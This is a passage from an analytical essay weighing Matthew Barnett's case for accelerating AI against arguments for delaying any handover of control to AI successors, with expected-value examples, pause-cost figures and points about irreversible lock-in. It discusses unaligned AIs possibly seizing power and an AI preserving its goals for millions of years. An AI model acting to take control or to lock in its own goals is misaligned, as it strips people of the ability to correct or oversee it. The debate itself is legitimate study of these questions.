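Some people simply prefer that humanity continue, as one of Barnett's critics said openly. Barnett tests this preference by offering a choice between two scenarios. In the first, everyone now alive gets 100 years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone endures two hellish years and dies in pain, and then a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the scenarios also differ greatly in how people now alive fare. A fairer test would give those people the same fate in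 both scenarios and change only the successors. Someone who then chose humans could be showing a real preference for humanity, even if it is weaker than their wish to avoid torment.

### Waiting to find out

It may seem wise to wait until someone knows whether AIs would be good successors. Millwood wanted to find out whether they were worthy successors before giving them power. Emre Kaplan argued that giving them power would probably be irreversible, and that a 2 percent better chance of utopia instead of mediocrity was worth far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

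Barnett replies that ignorance doesn't justify treating any option as the default, since AI values might be better than human ones, in which case delay risks entrenching the worse values. He adds that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that by the same reasoning, people in the eighteenth century should have delayed the industrial revolution. A commenter answers that caution might have been right then too, if people could have learned something useful by waiting.

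Irreversibility breaks the symmetry under certain conditions. Suppose an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or 0.5, and a human-guided one is worth 1. Handing over control today has an expected value of 1, the same as never doing so. People who kept control until they learned which kind of AI they had could hand it over only to the good kind, for an expected value of 1.25, but an irreversible handover today would rule this out.

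Waiting loses its advantage if people learn nothing in that time, or if they would refuse to hand over control whatever they learned. On Ord's figures, a 20-year wait carries a 1.8 percent risk of some other catastrophe, so it is worthwhile in this example if the chance that people both learn the truth and act on it is above about 7 percent. Barnett's reply is much stronger if the delay itself would be hard to undo, for instance because human rulers used the time to lock in their own values.

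This is also mainly a reason to delay giving up control, not necessarily to delay AI. Humans who built aligned AI could use it to study the question and still choose different successors later. Delaying AI itself makes sense on these grounds if developers don't yet know how to keep control of it.

### How Barnett gets from doubt to speed

This argument weakens the case for delay but gives no reason to hurry, because Barnett regards the long-run value of alignment as very uncertain and perhaps close to neutral. He supports acceleration because he also gives substantial weight to people now alive, whom advanced AI might save from ageing and disease.

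Barnett gives the example of a ten-year pause that halves a 2 percent risk of AI catastrophe. Assuming AI would have saved everyone who died during the pause, it would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, while lowering everyone's risk by only one percentage point. By the same count, a year of delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.83 points, so a year of safety research that cut the risk from 20 to 18 percent would easily justify the delay. The result therefore depends on Barnett's belief that alignment will probably be fairly easy. He also expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade with people instead of seizing power. He says he probably wouldn't accept a 40-point rise in the risk of extinction to cure ageing.

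Suppose f, the share of the future's value that AI successors would preserve, averages 0.9, and a pause lowers the takeover risk by one percentage point. The long-run gain is then a thousandth of the future's value. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a quadrillion future people, that is equivalent to a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Anyone who counts all those lives equally should still choose the pause, even if they accept most of what Barnett says about AI successors.

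Barnett avoids this conclusion by rejecting strong longtermism and doubting that anyone can predictably change the distant future. He thinks the effects of both alignment work on later values and acceleration may fade over time, so he mostly compares what each does for people in the near term. A commenter objected that the first generation to build AGI surely has more influence than the millionth over how much artificial sentience there will be in a trillion years. Finnveden and his co-authors describe mechanisms for lock-in that support this objection, since an AI able to preserve its goals for millions of years could make a bad choice of successor permanent.
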